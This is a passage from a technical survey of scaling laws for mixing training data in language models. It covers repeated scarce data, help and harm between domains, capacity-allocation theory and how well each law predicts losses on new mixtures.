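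The team tested the law by fitting it at each model size to the first half of training and predicting the second half. They also fitted it to the smaller models and predicted the largest. The table gives the R² of these predictions, weighted towards runs with a lot of repetition, for this law and for a version that counts repeated tokens as new.

| Scarce source | Later training: repetition counted | Later training: repeats as new | Largest model: repetition counted | Largest model: repeats as new |
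|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| High-quality web text | 0.71 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 | – | – |
| French | – | – | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Swahili | – | – | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The repetition term clearly improves forecasts of longer training but adds little to forecasts for a larger model. It matters much more for choosing a mixture. Sedova and colleagues measured how many training tokens a developer would waste by following each law's recommended share instead of the best one. At a fixed model size, the median waste was 26% for their law and 88% for the version that counts repeats as new. When the largest model was predicted from smaller ones, the waste from following their law was 24% on mathematics and 58% on German. On French and Swahili, every law recommended a share outside the range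 they had tried, so the measure was uninformative.

The formula also can't reproduce the rise in loss that the experiments showed once repetition became excessive. With the share fixed, D_eff grows with every additional token because the generic source never runs out, so the predicted loss always falls. The term γh doesn't change this, because it penalises a large share by the same amount however long training continues. The law can therefore predict a good share for a given length of training, but not when training should stop.

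Repetition can also make one domain's exponent look smaller than another's. For example, if a target domain has 100 million unique tokens and a 10% share of the training mix, with r₁ = 10, τ = 10 and β = 0.40, its effective number of tokens grows only 6.3-fold as total tokens rise from 10 to 100 billion. Plotting the data penalty against total tokens would then give an exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.40. With a larger model, a higher share or a smaller source, the curve could flatten more or even turn upwards. Small domains such as Wikipedia are most exposed to this, so a low exponent measured on one of them in a long run may reflect the size of the source more than its text.

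Most real mixtures contain several scarce sources. Sedova and colleagues tried two together, Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, in a 101-million-parameter model. They used the law for a single scarce source to choose the number of repetitions for each, which gave 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers. This one run had a lower average loss than the best run in a grid where the two sources' shares were proportional to their sizes. It did somewhat worse than two separate models, each trained on English and one of the two sources. It is unknown whether the fitted exponents hold for models with several billion parameters, since the largest model in the study had fewer than one billion.

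## How do the formulas handle domains that help or hurt each other?

The mixing laws of Shukor and colleagues absorb help and harm between domains into fitted coefficients. Other teams give the interaction its own term, so the fit shows its size and direction. Most of them measure it as a change in next-token loss, but Ma and Narayanan measure a classifier's loss, and *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* uses benchmark results.

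### A cost that shrinks and a benefit that stays

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models on seven pairs of data kinds, including speech with text, code with text and molecules with code, taking half the tokens from each. For each pair they fitted

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L₁(N, D₁) + L₂(N, D₂)] − C + A₁₂/N^(α₁₂) + B₁₂/(D₁ + D₂)^(β₁₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the single-domain laws, so the first part is the average loss of two separate models with N parameters each. C is a fixed reduction in loss, which the team attributes to information that the two domains share. The last two terms add the loss caused by competition between the domains in a finite model and a finite training run, and they shrink as N and D grow.

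The competition terms exceed C at small scale, so mixing raises the loss, but they fall below C as scale grows, and mixing then lowers it. The team calls the boundary, where the terms equal C, the competition barrier. Many combinations of model size and data lie on it, and the team chose the one that needs the least compute. For speech and text, that was a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens.

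Crossing the barrier lets one joint model with N parameters replace two separate models with N parameters each. This doesn't reduce training compute, because the joint model processes the same tokens as the two separate models combined, at the same model size.

To test the prediction, the team trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, on text and on both. The largest models were trained on 50 billion tokens and were more than four times the size of any model used in the fits. The 30-billion-parameter joint model crossed the barrier, as predicted.

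The comparison may make the joint model look better than it is, because the team compared perplexities instead of losses. Its description suggests that it used the ordinary average of the two single-domain perplexities as the baseline. If two domains don't interact, the joint model's loss is the average of the two losses, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of the two perplexities, which is lower than the ordinary average unless the two are equal. Suppose the perplexity is 18 on text and 3.6 on speech, which is what the team's formulas give for the largest single-domain runs if they describe perplexity. The ordinary average is 10.8 and the geometric mean is 8.0, so mixing would appear to cut perplexity by a quarter even though the domains had no effect on each other.

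The constant C is also doubtful, because it amounts to a lower floor for the mixture, and unrelated text can't lower the floor for speech. If C is positive for unpaired domains, the fit represents a temporary benefit as permanent. This objection doesn't apply to documents that contain both kinds of data, such as a picture with its caption, because each part helps to predict the other.

The training curves suggest that the competition is mainly over model capacity. In a 2.7-billion-parameter run on speech and text, speech perplexity stayed flat for roughly 15,000 steps while the average over both domains fell smoothly. Such pauses became rarer as models grew. Across pairs of domains, their frequency correlated strongly with the fitted α₁₂, the exponent of the model-size competition, but not with β₁₂.

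### Shrinking the model and the dataset

Khandelwal and colleagues leave C out, on the grounds that other modalities should not lower the floor of a target modality. Their law gives each modality m its own floor, coefficients and exponents, and the mixture changes only the effective model size and the effective amount of data:

L_m = E_m + A_m/N_eff^(α_m) + B_m/D_eff^(β_m)

This formula reduces to the 2023 one, without the constant, when two modalities have equal weights, similar exponents and weak interactions. The team fitted the general formula to 268 runs of its mixture-of-experts models, with up to 150 billion tokens. The runs covered each modality alone, pairs, three-way mixtures and repeated data.

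The effective model size is

N_eff = N exp(c_m(1 − h_m))

where h_m is the target's share of the training tokens, so 1 − h_m is the share of everything else. A negative c_m means that other data use up capacity. The fitted values were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. For a target with 10% of the tokens, the exponent is 0.9 × c_m, which gives the following results.

| Target with 10% of tokens | c | Effective model size | Rise in the model-size penalty |
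|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.46 | 0.66N | 15% |
| Vision | −0.85 | 0.47N | 47% |
| Audio | −1.87 | 0.19N | 71% |

On audio, a model with 8.3 billion parameters would perform like an audio-only model with about 1.5 billion. The effective size is the same fraction of N at every scale, so mixing always hurts audio, but the harm in nats shrinks along with the model-size penalty.

The modalities seem to hurt each other by competing inside the same experts, the parts of the model among which tokens are routed, rather than by each taking over its own experts. Text, vision and audio tokens were distributed over the experts in almost identical patterns, which became more alike as models grew.

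The effective amount of data is

D_eff = D_unique × φ(r) × exp(Σ_k v_(k→m) h_k)

D_unique is the number of distinct target tokens, φ discounts repeated passes, and v_(k→m) is the effect of source k on target m. With a trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens, vision has a 9% share and its v on text is −0.56, so the text counts as about 5% less data, a loss of about 50 billion tokens.

The table shows the six transfer coefficients. The last two columns give each coefficient's mean and standard deviation when the team refitted the law without one of the intermediate model sizes, and on random subsets of 90% of the runs.

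| Source → target | All runs | One model size left out | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | −0.56 | −0.64 ± 0.25 | −0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Text → vision | −0.58 | −0.65 ± 0.09 | −0.61 ± 0.09 |
| Vision → audio | −0.80 | −0.80 ± 0.09 | −0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Text → audio | −0.10 | −0.41 ± 0.33 | −0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Audio → text | +0.15 | +0.01 ± 0.37 | +0.04 ± 0.29 |
| Audio → vision | +0.13 | +0.10 ± 0.23 | −0.01 ± 0.21 |

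Vision harms both text and audio, and text harms vision. The effects of audio on text and vision are indistinguishable from zero, and the team treats audio as having no effect on either. The effect of text on audio is nearly as uncertain, although the team calls it mild. The estimate was −1.58 when the team fitted only the two smallest model sizes and −0.30 when it fitted the five smallest.

Part of the trouble is that the law can fit the same harm through either the effect of text on audio or the capacity coefficient for audio. The fit on the two smallest sizes has a strongly negative text effect and a capacity coefficient of only −0.81. In the full fit, the text effect is close to zero and the capacity coefficient is −1.87. More runs that vary model size and data separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

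The transfer coefficients also do little to improve the forecasts. Removing all six left the average error on the fitted runs about the same and raised the worst error from 2.2% to 2.6%. In contrast, removing the capacity term raised the average error by 38%, and removing the repetition term raised it by 49%. When the team predicted the largest model from the five smaller sizes, the worst error was slightly lower without the coefficients (2.2%) than with them (2.5%).

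A single coefficient can also hide opposite effects. When the team refitted the vision terms separately for captioning and image generation, the coefficient for text was +0.40 for the loss on caption tokens and −0.72 for the loss on image tokens. Text helps captioning but interferes with image generation, and the combined coefficient mostly reflects the second effect.

### How much repetition is worth

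The discount for repeated data has the same form as the one Sedova and colleagues used for scarce text. Under the fitted values, repeating a dataset endlessly is worth at most 2.0 passes over new data for vision and 2.8 for audio. For vision, the second pass is worth 63% of the first, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. For audio, the third pass is worth 43% of the first and the fifth 14%.

The training runs are consistent with the direction the law predicts, but they suggest that it may overestimate the value of repeated audio. Five passes over 5 billion audio tokens gave about the same loss as 10 billion new tokens, whereas the formula counts them as almost 13 billion. For scarce text, Sedova and colleagues found the lowest loss only after 15 to 20 passes. Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated text faster than dense models do, so the low tolerance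 for repetition may come partly from the architecture.

The team advises against more than two passes over the same data, but its worked example exceeds that limit. For a model with 120 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and equal weight on text, vision and audio, the mix calculated from the law would use 2.6 passes over a trillion vision tokens and 5.3 passes over 500 billion audio tokens, while leaving more than a third of the 15 trillion available text tokens unused.

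Repeated audio is attractive in the example partly because the formula counts repeated tokens in the share h. Going from one pass over the audio to 5.3 raises its share from about 3% to 18%, which increases its effective model size by about 30% even if the extra passes teach the model nothing new. It is unclear whether real models behave this way. The example also uses 100 times as many tokens as the longest run in the fit.

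### Predictions for runs outside the fit

The team tested the law on three runs that it had not used for fitting. One trained a larger model from scratch. The other two continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The table gives the error in the predicted loss and, in brackets, the size of that error as a share of the excess loss.

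| Run | Text | Vision | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch, 185 billion text tokens and 7.5 billion each of vision and audio | +2.5% (12%) | −0.1% (1%) | −2.1% (13%) |
| Continued on 10 billion text tokens and 20 billion each of vision and audio | −6.7% (21%) | +0.1% (1%) | −0.1% (1%) |
| Continued on 40 billion text tokens and 5 billion each of vision and audio | −1.0% (4%) | +1.7% (13%) | −0.1% (1%) |

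Eight of the nine predictions are within 2.6% of the observed loss, and five of those are also within 4% of the excess loss. The reported correlation of 0.999 between predictions and observations is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the losses on vision and audio are about twice those on text and any sensible formula would reproduce that gap.

The one large prediction error came from the order of training. When the text model moved to a mixture with only 20% text, its loss on text jumped and had not recovered by the end of the run. The law counts the 110 billion text tokens the same way regardless of when the model saw them, so it cannot represent forgetting.

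### Transfer between languages

Khandelwal and colleagues put transfer inside an exponential because a simpler count, which adds a weighted number of tokens from each source, can turn negative when a large source does harm. That simpler count comes from research on languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, analysed 774 training runs on a web collection with over 400 languages, using models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Their law is the Chinchilla law with D replaced by

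D_eff = D_t + Σ_i τ_i D_i + τ_other D_other

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, and τ_i is how much a token in language i is worth, as a fraction of a target-language token. The sum covers the three languages that most often share a mixture with the target, and the last term pools the rest. The formula discounts each count for repetition. Models trained on one language at a time had nearly parallel curves across six languages, which suggests that the languages have similar exponents.

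The team fitted several versions and scored each by R² on runs it had held out.

| Law | Random runs | Largest models | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| Target tokens only, repetition counted | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Other languages added as one pool | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Three languages weighted separately | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

A negative R² means that the law predicted worse than guessing the average. The two laws that fail on large models count only tokens in the target language, so they are weak baselines for data from multilingual runs. The table's more useful result is that counting the other languages as one pool was enough to forecast larger models, and weighting them individually mattered only for new mixtures.

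To measure transfer directly, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of one language and recorded the loss. It then counted how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on another needed to reach the same loss. If the second language neither helps nor hurts, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens and the transfer score is zero. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5. The team measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38 × 38 table from other training signals, with an R² of 0.85.

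Language pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs, so a typical pair interferes even with a shared script. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages. Transfer was roughly mutual between related languages such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, but across all pairs, the benefit from A to B had almost no correlation with the benefit from B to A (−0.11). A mixing law with one interaction constant per pair, like the one from 2023, can't represent this asymmetry.

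A second formula describes what happens as the number of languages K grows, with equal shares for each:

L = E + A K^φ/N^α + B K^ψ/D_t^β

The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so adding languages makes the model effectively smaller, but each language needs slightly fewer tokens of its own. To serve four times as many languages at the same quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.7 times as many tokens in total, which together take 3.8 times the compute.

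Four separate models would take four times the compute, so sharing saves only about 4%. It saves more in parameters, as with speech and text. If ψ were −0.03 instead of −0.04, the joint model would take slightly more compute than separate ones.

### Data that come in pairs

All of these formulas depend on how much of each domain is in the mixture. Ma and Narayanan argue that for images, audio and text, the number of examples that contain two kinds of data at once also matters. They fixed the number of images and of audio clips or sentences, and varied only the fraction that came as matched pairs.

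In the simplest task, a network receives a picture of four digits and audio of four digits, and has to output four digits. The first appears only in the picture, the second only in the audio and the third in both. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of one digit from the picture and one from the audio, so neither input alone gives any information about it. Unpaired examples lowered the loss on the first three outputs but never on the fourth.

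The loss on the last answer also didn't fall as a power law from the start. It stayed at the level of guessing until the network had trained on about 2,900 different pairs, and about 40,000 pairs counting repeats. In a harder task, judging a sentence about two photographs, the median threshold was about 2,600 pairs.

Their law adds four data penalties. One is for information found in both inputs, one for information found only in the first, one for information found only in the second, and one for information that exists only in the combination. The last penalty depends on the number of pairs n and has a threshold n*:

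L_pairs = B/(1 + (n/n*)^γ)

Below the threshold, the two kinds of data can complement each other: additional images make additional audio more valuable because together they supply the missing pairs. Ma and Narayanan extended the 2023 interaction law by multiplying its constant by the fraction of paired data. In their version, the value of another image doesn't depend on how much audio there is. The extension also drops the data competition term, so it doesn't fully test the original law.

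They fitted each law to runs in which fewer than half the examples were paired and predicted the loss when all of them were. The average error was 3.2% for their best version and 10.4% for the extended 2023 law. The improvement depends on the threshold and on a discount for unpaired data when there are few pairs to connect it to. Without them, the four-part law had an error of 9.9%. The best version was one of sixteen they tried. Most of the gap came from the digits. For predicting larger datasets, its advantage was small (4.5% against 5.1%).

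The order of the training data mattered here too. When the pairs came first, the network learned to combine the inputs but forgot how by the end of training. When they came last, the loss on the combined answer fell by 0.15 nats, compared with 0.60 when paired and unpaired examples alternated.

Accuracy showed the same patterns as the loss. But all three tasks are labeled classification, and Ma and Narayanan leave open whether their law holds for a model that learns by predicting the next token.

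### Synergy estimated from existing models

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* takes its evidence from models that already exist. The team collected 52 open-weight models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters, sorted their training data into eight domains and fitted a separate law for each of 11 benchmarks:

L = E + A/N^α + B D^(−β) × Π_k (h_k D)^(−γ_k h_k)

The combined exponent on D is β + Σ h_k γ_k, so each domain raises or lowers the rate of improvement in proportion to its share. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark where the same study found a much smaller data exponent without code, γ was 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics. Each percentage point of mathematics would therefore add about 0.013 to the exponent. On held-out models, the law had an R² of 0.92 on HumanEval, compared with 0.41 for a Chinchilla law that ignores the mixture.

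The team estimated the interactions partly from loss and partly from scores. For five tasks that require a written answer, it used the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, because over half the models solved no HumanEval problems. For the other six, it used accuracy or perplexity. It then converted all results to ranks on a bell curve, so the fitted exponents can't be compared with exponents for loss in nats. Lower loss on the correct answers was loosely associated with better scores, with rank correlations from −0.39 on one programming test to −0.72 on an instruction-following test.

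The estimates for single domains also rest on little variation between the models' mixtures. Two directions account for 95% of that variation, and mathematics never makes up more than a few percent of any mixture. The team describes its coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

A second version of the law adds a bonus when two training domains occur together. The bonus was largest for code with science and code with mathematics, and it was negative for mathematics with books. Topical similarity doesn't explain these results, since web text and books are more alike than code and mathematics but showed no bonus. The bonus grows with the logarithm of the scarcer domain's token count, so raising that count from 1 billion to 100 billion increases it by only about a fifth. In practice, the bonus depends almost entirely on whether both domains are present. Adding it raised the median R²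 across benchmarks only from 0.906 to 0.912.

The team tested the estimates by training small models on the mixtures the law predicted to be best and worst for three benchmarks, and on a mixture with equal shares of every domain. The table shows the loss on the correct answers in bits per byte.

| Benchmark and model size | Predicted best | Equal shares | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
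| HumanEval, 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems), 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K, 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions), 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval, 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, by a wide margin on programming. A mixture with equal shares beat the predicted best on IFEval at the smaller model size and lost to the predicted worst on GSM8K at the larger one. Even without a formula, a developer would put code and mathematics into the training data of a model meant for programming. Each model size was trained on only one amount of data, 3 billion tokens for the smaller and 5 billion for the larger, so the experiment tests the ranking of mixtures but not the claim that the mixture changes the exponent.

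## Can the mixing formulas be derived from how models learn?

The mixing formulas can be derived if a simplified picture of learning holds, in which a model acquires separate skills and learns the most useful ones first. The interaction terms in the formulas so far came from fitting curves to training runs, so they may not keep their shape at a larger scale. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng instead extend the skill and regression theories for a single source of data to several domains, and derive how the loss on each domain should depend on the mixture.

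### Dividing a fixed capacity

Dai and Zheng assume that domains share their most frequent skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, but no rare skills. In each domain, the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(b_i+1). A model that has learned the x_i most common skills of domain i then has an excess loss of c_i/x_i^(b_i) on that domain, where c_i sets how much the missing skills add to the loss. A small b_i means that rare skills make up much of the domain, so the loss falls slowly as x_i grows.

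The model has room for N skills in total. It is large enough to learn all H shared skills, which take up room only once, and it divides the rest of its capacity among the domains' rare skills. Training is assumed to find the division that gives the lowest loss on the training mixture:

minimise Σ h_i c_i/x_i^(b_i), subject to Σ (x_i − H) ≤ N − H

At the minimum, room for one more skill must reduce the weighted loss by the same amount in every domain, so h_i b_i c_i/x_i^(b_i+1) has the same value for all of them. If the developer raises one domain's weight, an extra skill there reduces the weighted loss by more, and the model moves capacity to that domain until the values are equal again. Total capacity is fixed, so the other domains get less and their losses rise.

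Suppose a fast-improving domain has b = 0.5, a slow one has b = 0.25, and each supplies half of the tokens. This example ignores the shared skills and uses coefficients for which the model gives each domain 50 of its 100 units of capacity, with excess losses of 0.200 nats on the fast domain and 0.400 on the slow one. If the fast domain's share of the tokens rises to 70%, the model gives it 65 units and the slow domain 35. The excess loss then falls to 0.175 on the fast domain and rises to 0.438 on the slow one.

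The loss on a domain can change even if its own weight stays the same. For example, if all domains have equal coefficients and b = 0.35, a domain with half of the tokens gets 50% of the capacity when one other domain supplies the rest, but 46% when two others supply a quarter each, which raises its penalty by 3%. BiMix would predict no change because it uses only the domain's own share. The additive law of Shukor and colleagues can represent the effect, but it needs constants for every pair of domains, whereas the allocation model needs three per domain (b_i, c_i and a floor).

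*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* starts from the same allocation problem but assumes nearly equal exponents to get a closed formula. Dai and Zheng leave the exponents free and solve the problem numerically for each mixture. With free exponents, the slowest domain takes a growing share of the capacity as the model grows. That fits the experiment behind the capacity-aware law, where the gains from a larger model differed between mathematics and general knowledge.

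### Why the best training mixture would equal the target

Dai and Zheng point out a flaw in their own allocation model, which is that the best training mixture is always the target mixture. If a developer wants the lowest loss under target weights w, setting the training weights h equal to w minimises exactly that loss. Any other h makes the model divide the same capacity differently, which can't give a lower loss under w.

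In the example with equal target weights, training on equal shares gives an average excess loss of 0.300, compared with 0.306 for a 70% and 30% split. For real models, however, when Shukor and colleagues combined several domains in one target, the best training weights under their fitted laws always differed from the target weights.

The allocation model predicted the losses on new mixtures slightly better than the additive law did, so the flaw would be easy to miss from prediction errors alone. A formula can describe the losses well and still be useless for choosing a mixture.

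### The data penalty

The allocation model leaves out the number of training tokens. A skill that fits within the model's capacity still has to appear in training often enough for the model to learn it.

To include this, Dai and Zheng extend the linear regression of Lin and colleagues, in which each direction of variation in the inputs plays the part of a skill. After D examples, the fraction of the initial error that remains on skill k of domain i is about

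exp(−2η D h_i/k^(b_i+1))

where η is the average learning rate over the run. The quantity D h_i/k^(b_i+1) is roughly how often the model has met the skill. Skills it has hardly met contribute almost their full amount to the loss, so, as in the single-source theories, the data penalty shrinks as (D h_i)^(−a_i), with a_i = b_i/(b_i+1).

The full law for the loss on domain i is

L_i ≈ c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i (D h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

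- x_i is the number of domain i's skills that fit in the model, found by solving the allocation problem for the given N and h.
- b_i is the capacity exponent, and c_i is the coefficient of the capacity penalty.
- D h_i is the number of training tokens from domain i.
- a_i is the data exponent, and A_i is the coefficient of the data penalty.
- E_i is the floor.

Dai and Zheng describe the data penalty as noise, but in their proof most of it comes from skills the model has not been trained on enough. Noise from random errors in the training answers shrinks at the same rate as that part of the penalty. Dai and Zheng assume this noise is small, because otherwise A_i would vary with the domain's weight.

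The domains interact only through x_i, because each domain's data penalty depends only on its own tokens. The penalty also moves the best training mixture away from the target. It gives the developer a reason to add tokens from domains that are hard to learn (those with a large A_i or a small b_i), even though this pulls the model's capacity away from the ideal split.

### Two domains at a growing scale

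Suppose each domain in the example starts with a data penalty equal to its capacity penalty, 0.200 for the fast domain and 0.400 for the slow one. The theory gives data exponents of 0.33 and 0.20. The table shows the excess losses under equal training weights when model size and tokens grow by the same factor.

| Growth in N and D | Capacity given to the fast domain | Excess loss, fast | Excess loss, slow | Average | Local exponent of the average |
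|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.164 | 0.467 | 0.315 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 31% | 0.069 | 0.276 | 0.172 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 0.029 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.24 |

One formula covers both domains at every scale and for any weights above zero, but no single exponent describes the total loss. The local exponent falls towards 0.20, the smallest of the four exponents in the law, as scale increases. It is an average of those four, weighted by how much excess loss each penalty still contributes, just as it would be if the domains did not interact. Competition for capacity doesn't change this, because the model has already divided its capacity optimally for the training mixture, so a small change in the division barely affects the total loss.

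Mixing does affect the individual domains, however. If the fast domain were trained alone, its capacity penalty would fall as N^−0.50. In the mixture, its capacity grows only as N^0.83 in the long run, so the penalty falls as N^−0.42. A model-size exponent measured in a mixture therefore depends partly on the mixture's slowest domain.

The best training mixture also changes with scale. When the target weights the domains equally, the best share of the fast domain is 48% at the starting scale and about 40% when N and D are 100 times larger. The additive law would give the same share at every scale. In this example, keeping equal shares at the larger scale raises the average excess loss by only about 0.5%.

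### When a mismatch helps

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies the data penalty without any competition for capacity. In its opening example, a student has 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The student knows both topics equally well at the start, and the error on each falls as 1/(hours spent on it). Studying in the exam's proportions gives an error of 2.0%. The best plan is 75 hours of European history and 25 of Chinese, which gives 1.6%.

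The reason is diminishing returns. After 90 hours on one topic and 10 on the other, an extra hour on the neglected topic removes 81 times as much error as an extra hour on the other, but the neglected topic counts for only a ninth as much in the exam. If all domains have the same coefficient and the same exponent β, the best share of domain i is proportional to w_i^(1/(β+1)). The resulting mixture always lies between the target weights and equal shares.

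The gain over training on the target's own proportions depends heavily on the exponent and the number of domains. With β = 0.28, which is close to some fits for text, the best mixture for the 90/10 target is 85/15, and it lowers the excess loss by only 0.5%. When one domain makes up 70% of the target and 99 small ones share the rest, the best mixture reaches the same excess loss with roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer tokens.

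Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the exponents differ, the best mixture lowers the coefficient of the total loss but doesn't change the rate at which it falls, which is still set by the domain whose loss falls most slowly. The best shares of the faster domains shrink towards zero as the data grow. With data exponents of 0.33 and 0.20, the faster domain's share would eventually fall by about a fifth for every tenfold increase in tokens.

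Their analysis of memorised facts is an exception. Suppose each fact is its own domain, the model learns it after seeing it once, and the frequency of fact k is proportional to k^−1.5. If there are at least as many facts as training examples, up to a constant factor, the error falls as D^−1/3 when facts are sampled at their natural frequencies and as D^−1/2 under the best sampling. In the skill theory, these are respectively the data exponent and the model-size exponent of a source with b = 0.5. Showing rare facts more often than they occur naturally would thus close the gap between the two exponents. A developer who can only set weights for whole domains, such as code or Wikipedia, can't do this, because the relative frequencies of facts within each domain don't change.

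The team also tested the idea on a transformer with about 50 million parameters. They invented 100,000 named functions on single digits. Each test problem chained 10 to 50 of them, and a few functions appeared far more often than the rest. When 30% of the training data consisted of single functions drawn uniformly, the model needed about 2.5 times fewer tokens to reach the same error as a model trained only on test-like problems. On problems with 10 functions, for instance, it needed 1.7 billion tokens instead of 4.1 billion. The added data also had a simpler format, with one function per example, so the change in frequencies may not explain the whole gain.

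Medvedev and colleagues prove that for almost every target mixture, training on some other mixture works better than training on the target mixture itself, unless the losses meet a special condition. The condition is that slightly increasing a domain's weight in both the training and target mixtures changes the total loss by exactly that domain's loss. With three or more independent domains, this is possible only if more data never changes the loss.

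The allocation model without the data penalty does meet the condition, for the same reason that competition leaves the local exponent's averaging rule intact. When the weights shift slightly, the model redivides its capacity, but this has no first-order effect on the total loss, so only the domain's own loss counts. The flaw that Dai and Zheng found is therefore the one exception that the theorem allows, and adding the data penalty removes it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit, which can be tiny, as the example with equal target weights shows.

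### What if domains share rare skills?

Real domains do share rare skills, such as the unusual algorithms found in both code and scientific papers. Dai and Zheng argue that this matters little because the overall frequency of a shared skill hardly changes when the mixture weights shift, so the model learns it either under every mixture or under none. Its effect on the loss is then nearly constant and becomes part of the fitted floor.

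A test of the argument used synthetic losses in which each rare skill had a probability p of belonging to several domains. The fitted law assumes no overlap, but its average error stayed low and stable up to p = 40%, with and without random noise added to the losses.

The test supports the argument at a fixed scale, but its losses came from simulated skills, not from trained language models. A term that is constant across mixtures also need not stay constant as models grow. A larger model learns more of the shared rare skills, so a floor that included the loss from those skills in small runs would be too high for a large run.

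Leaving out overlap also means that learning one domain's rare skills never lowers the loss on another. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* gives some evidence against this. On HumanEval, a single data exponent for all models explained only 17% of the variance in the loss, and models trained without mathematics had a lower exponent, as did models trained without code. Under Dai and Zheng's law, leaving out mathematics would not change the data exponent for code. The evidence is weak because the fitted exponents depend on an estimated loss floor and the models differed in more than their data.

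Other theories allow domains to share skills. *AutoScale* contains a theorem in which each skill has its own power law, and tokens from every domain count toward that skill, with a different coefficient for each domain.

Wu and colleagues show that overlap can raise the exponent itself. In their regression model, the target domain and an auxiliary domain vary along the same directions and share the same true answer, but the auxiliary domain has more of its variation in directions that are rare in the target. For example, suppose the variance along direction k falls as k^−3.2 in the target and k^−1.2 in the auxiliary domain, and the answer's dependence on direction k shrinks as k^−0.6. With n target examples and n^0.75 auxiliary ones, the error on the target falls as n^−0.77 using only the target data, n^−0.75 using only the auxiliary data, and n^−0.875 using both. Combining them helps because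 the target data determine the answer along the common directions, while the auxiliary data determine it along the rare ones.

This happens only if the two variance powers differ by more than one and the auxiliary data grows more slowly than the target data, but not too slowly (in the example, faster than n^0.55).

Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model with 81.5 million parameters. They used 4 million to about 20 million tokens of Stack Exchange text as the target data and drew the auxiliary data from the other six domains of SlimPajama. When the auxiliary data grew as n^1.25, the loss on the target fell faster with the mixture than with either source alone, but there was no noticeable advantage at n^0.75 or n^1.75. An intermediate growth rate worked best, as in the theory, but n^1.25 is outside the range that the theory allows. The target data also spanned only a fivefold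 range, which is too narrow to establish an exponent.

### From linear regression to transformers

Dai and Zheng's proof covers a linear model trained on squared error, with plain gradient descent and one pass over the data. The proof assumes how capacity is divided instead of deriving it from training, because the model is given the N directions with the most variance in the mixture. Experiments are needed to show whether training a transformer also puts capacity where it lowers the loss most. The uneven gains on mathematics and general knowledge are consistent with this, but they come from one mixture and three model sizes.

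The proof also requires N^(b_i+1) to exceed D by a factor that grows with D. Dai and Zheng call this condition mild, since developers typically train on about 20 tokens per parameter. But under this condition, the capacity penalty shrinks faster than the data penalty and eventually becomes a negligible part of the excess loss. The theorem is therefore most accurate where competition between domains matters least. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the two penalties are about the same size for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, so neither can be ignored.

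The theory also inherits the rule a_i = b_i/(b_i+1), which the fits by Brandfonbrener and colleagues contradict for all six text corpora. Dai and Zheng avoid the conflict by fitting a_i, b_i, c_i, A_i and E_i freely for each domain, so their comparisons with real training runs test the shape of the law but not the predicted link between a_i and b_i.

The law also gives no useful prediction for a domain that is missing from the mixture. As h_i approaches zero, the data penalty goes to infinity, so Dai and Zheng had to leave out the observations with zero weight when they fitted the law. They propose extending the theory to unseen domains and benchmark scores next.

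## Do the formulas hold on other corpora, architectures and scales?

The best mixing laws predict the loss on new mixtures of the same domains to within about 2%, and they remain useful for models several times larger than those in the fit. Almost no work has tested whether their fitted constants carry over to another corpus or architecture.

### New mixtures of the same domains

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng compared their own law with four earlier methods. They reused 64 models that Liu, Zheng and colleagues had trained for RegMix. Each has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 25 billion tokens of a different random mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. Dai and Zheng fitted each formula to some of the models and used it to predict the loss of the others on every domain.

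| Law | Fitted constants | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, full law | 85 | 1.5% | 0.034 |
| Dai and Zheng, without the data penalty | 51 | 2.1% | 0.051 |
| Additive law | 595 | 2.2% | 0.052 |
| BiMix | 34 | 3.0% | 0.144 |
| RegMix | – | 6.5% | 0.136 |
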